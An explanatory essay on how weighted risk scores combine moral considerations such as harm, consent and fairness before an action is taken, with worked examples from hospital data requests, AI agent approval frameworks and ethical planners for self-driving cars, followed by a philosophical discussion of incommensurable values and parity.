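# What is lost when moral considerations are collapsed into one risk score before acting

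## What does it mean to act on a single moral risk score?

A single risk score combines ratings on several considerations into one number, which people or software then use to decide what to do. A bank may score a job before automating it, and a government may score decision-making software before an office starts using it. Transplant services score patients waiting for a lung. The considerations combined in a score often differ in kind, such as the chance of an injury and whether the people affected consented.

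The technique comes from multi-criteria decision analysis rather than from AI. This is a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict, and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains it to British civil servants. People who build league tables of countries work in much the same way. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* explains how to choose indicators, rescale and weight them, and combine them into a total.

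### The steps of a scoring design

A hospital might get requests from outside firms that want to use software to search its patient records for missed diagnoses. The small office that answers each request first chooses to consider harm to patients if the records leak, consent, and fairness, meaning whether the software's mistakes would fall mostly on some groups of patients.

The office then rates every request on each of these, from 0 (no concern) to 100 (the worst possible). Both ends of the scale need definitions. For consent, 0 might mean that every patient agreed in writing and 100 that every patient refused. The Government Analysis Function gives the factual part of this work to subject experts, who should report how an option performs without adding their own preferences. A separate group of decision-makers supplies the preferences.

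Those preferences enter mainly through the weights. A weight is the number that fixes how much one consideration counts against the others, and by convention the weights add up to 1. The office gives harm 0.5, consent 0.3 and fairness 0.2. It multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results:

$$S = 0.5h + 0.3c + 0.2f$$

Scalarization is the mathematical term for any step that turns a list of ratings into one number. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) presents the weighted sum as the most straightforward version before covering more general formulas.

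The threshold comes last. It is the score at which the permitted action or the required oversight changes. The office has two thresholds, 30 and 60. The hospital sends the records if the score is below 30, has a member of staff examine the request if it is from 30 to 60, and refuses if it is above 60.

| | Harm (weight 0.5) | Consent (weight 0.3) | Fairness (weight 0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
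| Request A | 10 | 80 | 0 | 29 |
| Request B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 29 |

In request A, nobody asked the patients for consent, though the firm's security is excellent and its software works equally well for everyone. In request B, almost every patient agreed, but a leak is more likely and the software works less well for some groups. Both requests score 29, so the hospital sends both sets of records without anyone reviewing either request.

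The weighted sum is a compensatory rule: a good enough rating on one consideration can offset a bad rating on another. With weights of 0.3 for consent and 0.5 for harm, a rating ten points worse on consent adds three points to the total, and a rating six points better on harm removes them. The weights fix this trade-off even if nobody in the office has thought about it. Consent can contribute at most 30 points and harm at most 50, so no consideration can reach the threshold for refusal by itself, however bad its rating.

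The decision therefore depends heavily on how the weights are chosen. If the office moved harm to 0.4 and consent to 0.4, request A would rise to 36 and go to a member of staff, while request B would drop to 26. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) prefers swing weighting, which bases each weight on how much the gap between the worst and the best option matters. It rejects basing weights only on how important each consideration is, and gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety does little to separate them and should get a low weight.

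Weighting a criterion by how much the options differ on it makes sense for ranking cars, but it suits a threshold less well. If none of the firms that write to the hospital has asked the patients, the requests don't differ on consent, so consent gets almost no weight and all of them may score below the threshold of 30. Designers can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale without looking at the options, which the Government Analysis Function allows for. Someone still has to judge how much weight the difference between full consent and none should get. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from the bank Santander's AI laboratory for deciding which jobs to hand to machines, openly describes its weights as a governance choice, which the laboratory settled by internal consensus.

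Other formulas give good ratings less power to offset bad ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls the weighted sum "transparent but compensatory" and compares it with a geometric version, which raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If the hospital's ratings are reversed so that 100 is good, both requests score 71 on the weighted sum. On the geometric version, request A falls to about 59 because of its one very bad rating, while request B stays near 70. The geometric version still contains no absolute requirement, so the paper recommends both versions only as secondary summaries, alongside limits that no total can override. The Government Analysis Function has a similar fix, which sets a minimum for each criterion and removes options that fail it before any ratings are added.

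### Risk, moral considerations and decision rules

A moral risk score usually includes much that is not risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common senses of the word. The one now standard in many technical disciplines is an expected value, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. In this sense, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill fifty people is a risk of 0.05 deaths. The EU's AI Act is slightly looser. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying that the two be multiplied.

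A moral consideration is anything that counts morally for or against an act, such as consent, a promise, a right, or the fact that a burden falls on one group. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of two people on a high building. One throws a brick at a passer-by, and the other throws a brick without checking whether anyone is below. If the first person has bad aim, the odds of injury could be equal, but the acts would still differ because only the first person meant to hurt someone. A probability and a severity do not record intention, consent, or how risks and benefits fall on different people, though all of these are part of the act of imposing a risk. In the hospital's sum, only harm is a risk in the technical sense, because a score of 80 for consent does not mean an 80% chance of anything.

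The AI Act raises this difficulty because it covers harms to fundamental rights, among others. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* treats combining risk with rights as a puzzle, because "risk" implies a quantity, while a right seems to call for a qualitative judgment.

Probability becomes relevant again when someone is unsure whether an act would break a duty. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, but hardly anyone thinks the duty not to kill forbids the trip. So people who believe in moral constraints (limits on what a person may do, whatever the benefits of breaking them) are drawn to a threshold, which permits an act only if the chance of a violation is below, say, 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out two objections. The first is that the figure looks arbitrary,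 since nothing obvious favours 0.1% over 0.2%. The second is that acts that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the limit is 10% and each of two acts carries an independent 8% chance of wronging someone. Each act passes, but the chance that at least one of them wrongs someone is about 15%, so the pair fails. Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply separately to each person who might be wronged, but the same problem arises when several small risks fall on one person.

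Any system that scores one request at a time is open to this problem. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues address a practical case, in which a bank can automate a process step by step, and each step scores as safe, while the staff become less able to run the process by hand. Their protocol raises a separate warning once automated steps take up 80% of the process's working time, unless a regulator requires a human somewhere in the process.

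A decision rule takes the ratings, whatever they measure, and returns an instruction. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which a person can follow. The hospital's staff may believe that consent matters because patients have a right to control their records, and still use a weighted sum because two people have four hundred requests to answer. Whether they should use it depends on how often the sum gives the wrong instruction, how bad those mistakes are, and what the staff would do without it, so showing that rights do not behave like points on a scale does not settle the question.

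### Computed scores and listed tiers

Many systems report a risk tier, such as low or high, that carries a fixed set of duties or checks. Some tiers are calculated from scores. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up points from weighted questions and converts the resulting percentage into one of four levels. Others involve no arithmetic. Under *Article 6* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a system counts as high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use appears on a list in an annex.

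With a computed score, the owner of a system can dispute a rating or a weight, and a good answer on one question can make up for a bad answer on another. With a list, the owner can mainly dispute whether the system fits an entry or an exception. Lawmakers weighed the considerations when they wrote the list, and nobody weighs them again for each case.

A tier can also be based on ratings without letting low ratings offset high ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how easily someone can undo its actions. An agent with eleven 1s and a single 3 averages about 1.17, which looks harmless, but ARC puts it in the highest-risk tier because one 3 is enough. ARC also uses the average to separate medium from low risk, but under the stated rules the average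 never changes the result, because an agent is low-risk only if every rating is 1, and a single 2 makes it medium. The tier therefore depends almost entirely on the worst rating. The drawback is that an agent with one 3 lands in the same tier as an agent with twelve.

### Why designers want one number

The most obvious reason to act on a single score is speed. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a scoring framework for AI agents, assumes that people cannot constantly watch a fully autonomous agent. Its sample bands let the agent act without review when the score is below 30 out of 100 and call in a human at 60 or above. A numerical threshold also specifies when to call in a human, whereas an instruction like "ask someone if the case seems serious" leaves the agent, or a tired official, to decide what "serious" means.

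A single score is also attractive because two clerks who agree on the ratings get the same total, and an auditor can retrace it later. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues keep language models out of the scoring for this reason. The models may break a process into tasks or write up the result, but a fixed formula computes the score from a structured form.

Their protocol also contains the best argument for a total, which is that separate limits cannot detect risks that add up. It first tests a job against four separate limits, each at 0.70, for the loss of unwritten expertise, lost resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. A job that scores 0.65 on all four passes every test. But its weighted average is also 0.65, above the protocol's limit of 0.60 for the total, so the bank keeps a human supervisor over the machine instead of automating the job outright, as it would have done under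 the separate limits alone.

### Where something can go missing

A moral consideration can be lost before anyone rates anything if the designers leave it out of the score. It then has, in effect, a weight of zero, and no later step restores it. For example, the hospital's office never asked whether the firms plan to sell what they learn.

Rating a consideration also loses information, even for harm, which seems the easiest to express as a number. The encyclopedia entry on risk compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a rating by expected deaths favours concentrating the risk on one person. That may seem unfair, but the harm rating leaves out fairness, which counts only if the designers have included it as a separate consideration.

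The scores must then be combined, and the Government Analysis Function warns that a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the level of a third. If a participant answers a question about trade-offs with "it depends", this condition may not hold. Moral trade-offs are likely to prompt that answer. For example, how much extra danger a fairer service would justify may well depend on whether the patients agreed to the danger, but the hospital's formula fixes the rate between harm and fairness at 0.5 to 0.2 whether or not they agreed.

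Finally, an office can discard the separate ratings once it has the total. If a member of staff sees only that request A scored 36 under the revised weights, she does not know that the problem is consent and may spend the afternoon checking the firm's encryption. This is the easiest of the losses to prevent, since the ratings already exist. Satta Chiris and Mishra supplement the total with a risk profile that breaks the risk down by dimension and measures how unevenly it is spread, so that a low score with one alarming component can still prompt a targeted review.

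## How do such scores decide what an AI agent or a self-driving car does?

In the hospital, one person adds up the ratings and another sends the records or holds them back. An AI agent can rate its own next action and carry it out seconds later, so the score may be the only check before a bad plan takes effect. AURA, which Satta Chiris and Mishra published in October 2025, describes every step from the ratings to the instruction.

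### How AURA approves an action

AURA scores one action at a time, such as submitting a form. A language model describes the context, for instance that the website is untrusted. It also proposes ways the action could be risky and rates the action on each, from 0 to 1. People can correct these steps. If the action exactly matches an earlier one, AURA reuses the old score, which saves time but repeats any mistake until someone edits the record.

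Satta Chiris and Mishra took a core list of dimensions, including privacy, fairness and accountability, from eleven governance frameworks. They suggest one possible weighting of 50% for the core dimensions, 40% for dimensions specific to an industry, and 10% for dimensions specific to the action. Under that weighting, a danger specific to one action can add at most 10 points to a score out of 100, however serious it is.

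The total is a weighted sum with two layers, which AURA then rescales:

$$\gamma = \sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{\gamma}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Here $s_{c,d}$ is the rating on dimension $d$ in context $c$, $p_{c|d}$ is that context's share within the dimension, and $u_d$ is the dimension's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 100. If the score falls between the sample thresholds of 30 and 60, AURA applies safeguards such as a confirmation prompt, rather than approving the action automatically or passing it to a person.

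The paper's main example is an agent about to create an account on an untrusted site, which requires sending personal data such as the user's email address. AURA rates the action 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, for a total of 0.58, or 58 out of 100. So the agent stops, asks the user to confirm the email address, verifies the user's identity and only then submits the form. Asking for confirmation suits the problem because a user who confirms has partly consented. AURA can choose this safeguard because it keeps the separate ratings as well as the total.

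The total is two points below 60, where the band that brings in a person begins. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't give the weights or the ratings for the other two dimensions, privacy and cascading impact. If all five dimensions counted equally, the consent rating would have to rise from 0.80 to 0.90 for the total to reach 60. The response at 60 is also a setting, because the paper's list of default safeguards has AURA block the action at that score instead of passing it to a person.

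The user's stored preferences can override the risk score by making her consent a condition for acting. If she never allows the agent to submit personal data by itself, AURA keeps referring such actions to her until she explicitly agrees, whatever the total score.

### One bad rating among good ones

Suppose an agent at a clinic wants to add a patient's anonymised record to a research collection, and the patient has refused. Consent gets the worst possible rating, 1.0. Privacy, security, fairness and reversibility each get 0.1, since the record is anonymous, the collection is well protected and the clinic can delete the entry later. With equal weights, the score is

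$$100 \times \frac{1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{5} = 28$$

and the sample bands approve the action automatically.

AURA's measure of how unevenly risk is spread should pick this up. The measure is the variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Here it is $(0.72^2 + 4 \times 0.18^2)/5$, or about 0.13. An optional "concentration" figure, which converts the variance to a scale from 0 to 100, is 72. Satta Chiris and Mishra list variance among the signals that can trigger human review, but their sample bands contain no condition on it. The instruction for scores below 30 is to approve, and the spread of risk matters only for scores between 30 and 60, where it affects the choice of safeguards. The paper gives no threshold for high variance. Whether anyone reviews the clinic's request therefore depends on which parts of the framework the clinic switches on and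 which of them takes precedence.

Adding a variance limit to the bands would help, though not reliably. If the clinic used ten dimensions, with consent at 1.0 and the other nine at 0.2, the score would still be 28, but the variance would fall to about 0.06 and the concentration to 48. Both would fall because of the added dimensions, even though the patient's refusal is as strong as before.

A rule about consent itself doesn't have this weakness. AURA allows such rules, and they usually override other safeguards. One of its example rules escalates an action if the legal risk is medium or the overall risk is high, and a clinic could write the same kind of rule for consent. The clinic would have to write it in advance, so someone there must already have decided that good ratings elsewhere can't make up for a refusal.

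The web-form case is an illustration, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often the bands lead to the wrong instruction. The ratings may also be unreliable. Satta Chiris and Mishra conclude from earlier research that language models alone can't provide reliable or accountable risk evaluation in most contexts, which is why they add human review.

### Checks outside the sum

Several designs from 2026 protect the most important considerations by keeping them out of the sum. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), fixed checks enforce non-negotiable rules, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. A risk score determines only whether an otherwise allowed action needs extra approval or more detailed logging. Under such a ban, the web-form agent would have had to ask the user first, regardless of its score.

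*VITAL* (2026), a scheme for AI agents in drug trials, starts with a base rating for what the agent does, from 1 for the simplest retrieval to 10 for the most autonomous work. It multiplies this rating by factors for reversibility, transparency and risk to patients. Multiplying gives patient risk more weight than adding would, but the base rating still dominates. With all three factors at their maximum (1.5, 1.5 and 3), an agent with a base of 1 scores 6.75, which is less than the 7 given to an agent that carries out limited actions with no plausible effect on patients. *VITAL* therefore sets minimum classes for agents that deal with patients directly or nearly so, regardless of their scores.

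In the framework by Liu and colleagues, a single top rating is enough to put an agent in the highest risk tier. They rate four of seven typical agents as high-risk, three as medium and none as low. One of the four, a decision-support tool, is rated high-risk only because it handles regulated data.

They consider the objection that this is too restrictive, noting that Britain's National Health Service gained a great deal from ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. That is a fair answer for a tier that leads to outside validation and closer monitoring, since the product can still go ahead. It would be weaker if one top rating stopped an agent in the middle of a task.

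### A car that adds up four principles

A self-driving car can't wait for a reviewer, and it can't decline to act, because braking also puts people at risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that chooses a trajectory in two stages.

At each time step, the software generates many trajectories (paths the car could take, with a speed at each point) and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is again an expected value, here the expected harm from a collision, with harm rated from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from a statistical model of American crash records and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, but deliberately ignores age and gender. Mass matters a great deal because, when a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed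 changes fifteen times as much as the car's.

The software then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One test is the maximum acceptable risk, a limit that a trajectory may exceed only if the car has no better option. The car must choose from the highest level that contains a trajectory. It may not overtake dangerously if it can stay behind the cyclist, but if every trajectory exceeds the limit, it still picks one.

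Within that level, the trajectory with the lowest cost wins. For valid trajectories, the cost adds up risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car gets where it is going). A faster trip can therefore still offset some extra danger to a pedestrian, as long as the danger stays under the limit. If no valid trajectory exists, only the risk cost counts:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

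| Principle | Formula, for $n$ road users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ | Penalises a high average risk |
| Equality | $J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert$ | Penalises differences in risk between people |
| The worst-off | $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma \ge 1$ | Penalises the worst possible harm, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, with $0 \le r_i < 1$ | Discounts risk to people who helped to cause it |

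$R_i$ is the risk to person $i$, $H_i$ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and $r_i$ is the person's share of responsibility, for example for breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues keep $r_i$ below 1 so that the car always gives some weight to everyone's safety. The formula as printed doesn't quite achieve this, because it divides total risk by $n$ but not responsibility. With two road users and an $r_i$ of 0.6, the sum of those two terms would fall as the danger to the responsible person rose. Geisslinger and colleagues plainly intend the opposite, so the responsibility term should presumably be divided by $n$ too.

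The reason for adding the principles up comes from *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), which argued that each principle fails when used alone. Minimising total risk ignores who bears it. Following equality alone would mean choosing two certain deaths over a 1% chance that one person suffers a trivial injury. Following concern for the worst-off alone would mean choosing certain, near-maximal harm to a whole group over a 1% chance of maximal harm to one person.

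The planner gets both of these cases right with the sum, which is a point in favour of combining moral principles in one number. With every weight and $\gamma$ set to 1 and responsibility left out, the two certain deaths score 2 and the small chance of a trivial injury scores about 0.01. In the other case, with a group of one, the near-maximal harm to both people scores 1.98 and the 1% chance scores about 1.02.

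Closer choices depend on the weights. Suppose one trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.010 and a cyclist 0.030, while another gives each of them 0.025. If the worst possible harm is the same on both, the second trajectory scores lower on the other two terms, 0.025 against 0.040, so the planner chooses it and accepts a quarter more total risk in exchange for equality. Now let the worst possible harm be 0.30 on the first trajectory and 0.32 on the second. The first now scores lower, 0.340 against 0.345, because the second's slightly worse crash outweighs its gain in equality, however improbable that crash is. Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence, since the term for the worst-off leaves out probability and can easily be ten times as large as the others. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks that term, but someone has to choose the value of $\gamma$ too.

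Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide, and tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to clearly less risk than the selfish one, and raised the car's own risk by a smaller amount. These risks are the planner's own estimates, however. When the researchers added up the harm from crashes in the simulation, the total for pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They didn't test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

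A follow-up, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), tried to quantify the limit by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport. It also found that lower limits can reduce risk, again in 2,000 simulated scenarios. This early work showed that a car could compute such a sum while driving, but not that doing so makes roads safer.

### The 2025 successor

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the harm model and all of the four principles except responsibility. Its agent, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The three principles have equal weights of 3.33, and the agent learns to keep their sum low during training, whereas the sum was previously used to rank trajectories on the road.

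The more interesting change is that EthicAR counts risk separately from the other aims of driving. It rewards speed, progress and arrival, and adds up an ethical cost whose average over many drives must stay under a cap, so a single drive can exceed the cap. Below the cap, training doesn't trade risk for speed at a fixed rate, whereas the earlier planner did for valid trajectories. The ethical cost itself, however, still trades equality against total risk.

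Li and Okhrin tested the agent on 75 scenarios not used in training, drawn from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. With the strictest cap, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, against 0.398 for an agent trained without any ethical cost. An agent with the same ethical cost simply deducted from its reward averaged 0.158. The cap alone does not seem to explain this difference, because two other capped agents, each missing one part of EthicAR's learning method, averaged 0.165 and 0.213. A version of EthicAR trained to protect only itself averaged 0.099. Most of the improvement over the agent without an ethical cost therefore came from training the car to avoid risk of any kind, and the ethical principles account for a smaller part.

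Learning also makes the decision harder to inspect. Geisslinger and colleagues valued risk-based planning partly because investigators could look up the car's calculations after a crash. EthicAR's network outputs a target speed and position without first calculating a score for each principle.

### What the rating of harm includes

One recent score has no rating for consent at all. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, proposed it in July 2026 to determine how much testing a bank's AI agent needs before it may run:

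$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

The impact rating $I$, from 1 to 10, measures the "maximum potential financial or operational harm" from a wrong output. $A$ rates the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5. $T$ adds points for each tool the agent can use, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, with the total capped at 20. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the strictest tier, and those that score below 15.2 go into the lightest.

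The limit on $T$ keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many read-only tools. A document indexer with 60 such tools scores 9.2 and stays in the lightest tier, whereas adding everything up would give it 32 and put it near the top. But the limit also means that tools can add at most 8 points, and four irreversible tools are enough to reach that maximum. An agent could read employees' private messages without their consent and report some of them to managers. If the manager responsible rates its impact at 2 because the bank stands to lose little money, the agent scores 14 and gets the lightest testing, even with full autonomy and the maximum for tools.

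A careful manager might count a possible lawsuit as operational harm and rate the impact higher, but the employees' lack of consent would still count only through the harm it might do to the bank. A high score also doesn't guarantee the right tests. The bank's credit-decision agent scores 33.8 and gets the strictest testing, but the tests listed for that tier check for hidden malicious instructions, mishandled tool settings and later changes in the agent's reasoning, not for unfair refusals of credit.

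Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj stop an agent when another agent it depends on fails its tests, rather than letting this score decide whether the agent may run. They point out that a fixed cut-off on the score would shut down the most consequential agents just for being consequential. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure stopped exactly the six that relied on the failed agent, directly or through others.

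### When to bring in a person

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, came out in the same month with a companion report on AI agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) tie human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Under this guidance, an irreversible action needs approval even if nothing else about it looks worrying. Under AURA's sample bands, an action rated 1.0 on reversibility and 0.1 on four other equally weighted dimensions would go ahead without approval.

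The Consensus doesn't specify how to combine risk, reversibility and sensitivity, so a company could follow it with a separate trigger for each or with a weighted sum. Some products already use triggers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that browses the web, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

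Triggers like these use up people's attention. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or more uncertain actions. Approval fatigue is the best practical reason to let a score filter what reaches a person, since review offers no protection if the reviewer approves everything. But approving more isn't always a sign of inattention. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

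## Do moral considerations share a common scale?

A score can help reviewers who have time for only a few cases find the worst ones, provided the cases really do fall into an order from better to worse. The hospital's requests A and B give some reason to doubt that they do. Both scored 29, but A's main problem was missing consent and B's was weaker security. The formula counts them as equally worrying, so any small change in either score breaks the tie. If better encryption lowered A's harm rating from 10 to 8, A would score 28 and count as the better request. The encryption does improve A, but it is much less clear that so small a change could settle whether missing consent is worse than weak security.

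Philosophers discuss such cases using the term "incommensurability", which has several meanings. Only some of these meanings are a problem for every kind of single score.

### What "incommensurable" means

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that this original example wasn't genuine, because the real numbers put both lengths on one scale.

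Chang reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that lack a common cardinal scale, which is a scale with a unit, such as degrees for temperature. Values without a common unit can still be ranked. Someone may be sure that breaking a promise to a dying friend is worse than turning up late for dinner, yet find it meaningless to call it forty times worse. A single score can represent that ranking if people ignore the size of the gaps between the numbers. A weighted sum is harder to justify, because it sets a fixed trade-off between consent and harm, which requires a common unit.

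The British philosopher James Griffin also counted trumping and discontinuity as kinds of incommensurability. One value trumps another if any amount of the first outranks any amount of the second. With discontinuity, *enough* of the first outranks any amount of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that both are compatible with exact measurement, and simple formulas bear this out. If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a weight of 101 on one consideration and 1 on another lets a single point of the first outweigh everything the second can contribute. (If ratings can be as fine as anyone likes, no fixed weights achieve this, since a small enough difference on the first consideration always loses to a large one on the second.) For discontinuity, the lesser value has to level off:

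$$V = a + \frac{10\,b}{b+1}$$

However large $b$ grows, it adds less than 10 to the score, so ten units of $a$ outrank any amount of $b$. The score is still a single number, but it is no longer a weighted sum of the two amounts.

Two options are incommensurable, in the sense that threatens any single score, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Numbers cannot even rank such a pair, as Rabinowicz (2009) observes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. "Incomparable" is a stronger word, for options between which no positive relation of value holds. The two words apply to the same pairs if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, which Chang denies.

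### Plural values don't settle the matter

The modern debate owes much to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin held that fundamental values such as justice and mercy can't all be fully realised together, so a judge who punishes as justice requires gives up some mercy. This claim is associated with value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which don't reduce to a single one such as pleasure.

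Options can sometimes be ranked even when they serve different values. The hospital's formula treats consent and harm as separate considerations and still ranks every pair of requests. A pluralist who thought its weights were correct would find no two requests incommensurable. A pluralist who rejects the weights can still rank many pairs, such as those where one option is better on every value. Pairs where much more is at stake for one value than for the other are also easy to rank. For example, it is clearly better to tell a small lie that saves a life than to let someone die by telling the truth, even though honesty and human life are different values.

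Believing in only one value doesn't guarantee that outcomes can be ranked. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that if one painful ordeal is much longer and another much more intense, there may be no precise truth about which is worse, even when both are bad only because they are painful.

Any comparison also needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is supposed to be better than another. An act that promotes liberty and one that promotes equality may be hard to rank overall, but the first is easily better at increasing liberty. A covering consideration can be just a list, such as "everything that matters morally about this request", but a list has no weights, so naming one doesn't guarantee an answer. Pluralism is compatible with incommensurable options, but showing that any exist takes a further argument.

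### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, who in 1986 imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
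3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If the careers were equally good, the pay rise would have made law the better one.

A moral case of the same form is based on Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France. The student could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach England and join the Free French. Suppose that neither choice is morally better, and that the journey then becomes slightly safer, raising his chance of arriving from 50% to 51%. Leaving is now better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than staying. If that is right, the original choices were not equally good.

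Premise 2 is the most secure. The argument requires only one improvement that makes an option better overall, and a safer journey with nothing else changed is surely one. Not every improvement would do, since Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows that improving one feature can make the whole worse, as when extra pleasure unbalances a life. The inference is also secure. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the conclusion but accept that it follows from the premises.

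Premises 1 and 3 are the weak ones. Both state that one thing is not better than another, and someone who cannot tell which is better can easily conclude, wrongly, that neither is.

### Could one option be better without anyone knowing?

The ignorance view holds that one of the careers is better or they are exactly equal, and that people can't work out which is true. This is quite plausible. Careers and moral duties involve unknown futures and very different benefits, and people get much easier comparisons wrong. Someone who couldn't find a hidden answer might well feel that there was none. The view also assumes nothing beyond ordinary human error.

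Chang replies with an example in which coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant about how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

This is convincing about drinks, but nobody has the same authority over whether abandoning a mother is worse than abandoning a war. For such cases, Chang describes a hiring committee that reads everything two philosophers have written, takes advice and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the members aren't uncertain, because they have positive evidence for their verdict. Anyone who thinks they are mistaken must explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. That shifts some of the burden, but one possible explanation is that a careful committee can tell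 that two candidates are close without being able to detect a small difference between them.

Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on judging particular cases. Law is the better career if it pays enough and the worse one if it pays too little. Assume that a single dollar can never turn law from the worse career into the better one. Then the two careers can't be equal at any salary, because if they were, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those salaries are only a dollar apart. Law can't jump from worse to better either. So at some salaries it must be neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

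The assumption about a dollar resembles the premise of an ancient puzzle, the sorites. If losing one hair never makes a man bald, a man could lose all his hair without becoming bald. Most people think the puzzle arises because "bald" is vague. Chang denies that the salary argument has quite this form, but concedes that its appeal might depend on "better" being vague.

### Is there no relation between the options, or a fourth one?

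Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, which accepts the premises as stated. He thought incomparability also explained why some offers are insulting. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He didn't infer that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason.

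Chang objects that the attitude is one-sided, since people who would never sell a friendship might gladly give up money to gain one. If friendship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other. The one-sidedness fits better with discontinuity, in which a friendship outranks money, at least up to some very large sum.

Chang's larger objection is that Raz moves too quickly from "not better, worse or equal" to "incomparable". Chang's example assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they aren't equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a tiny difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair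 incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo. If this chaining argument works, the two artists are comparable though neither is better and they aren't equal, and Chang says that they are *on a par*.

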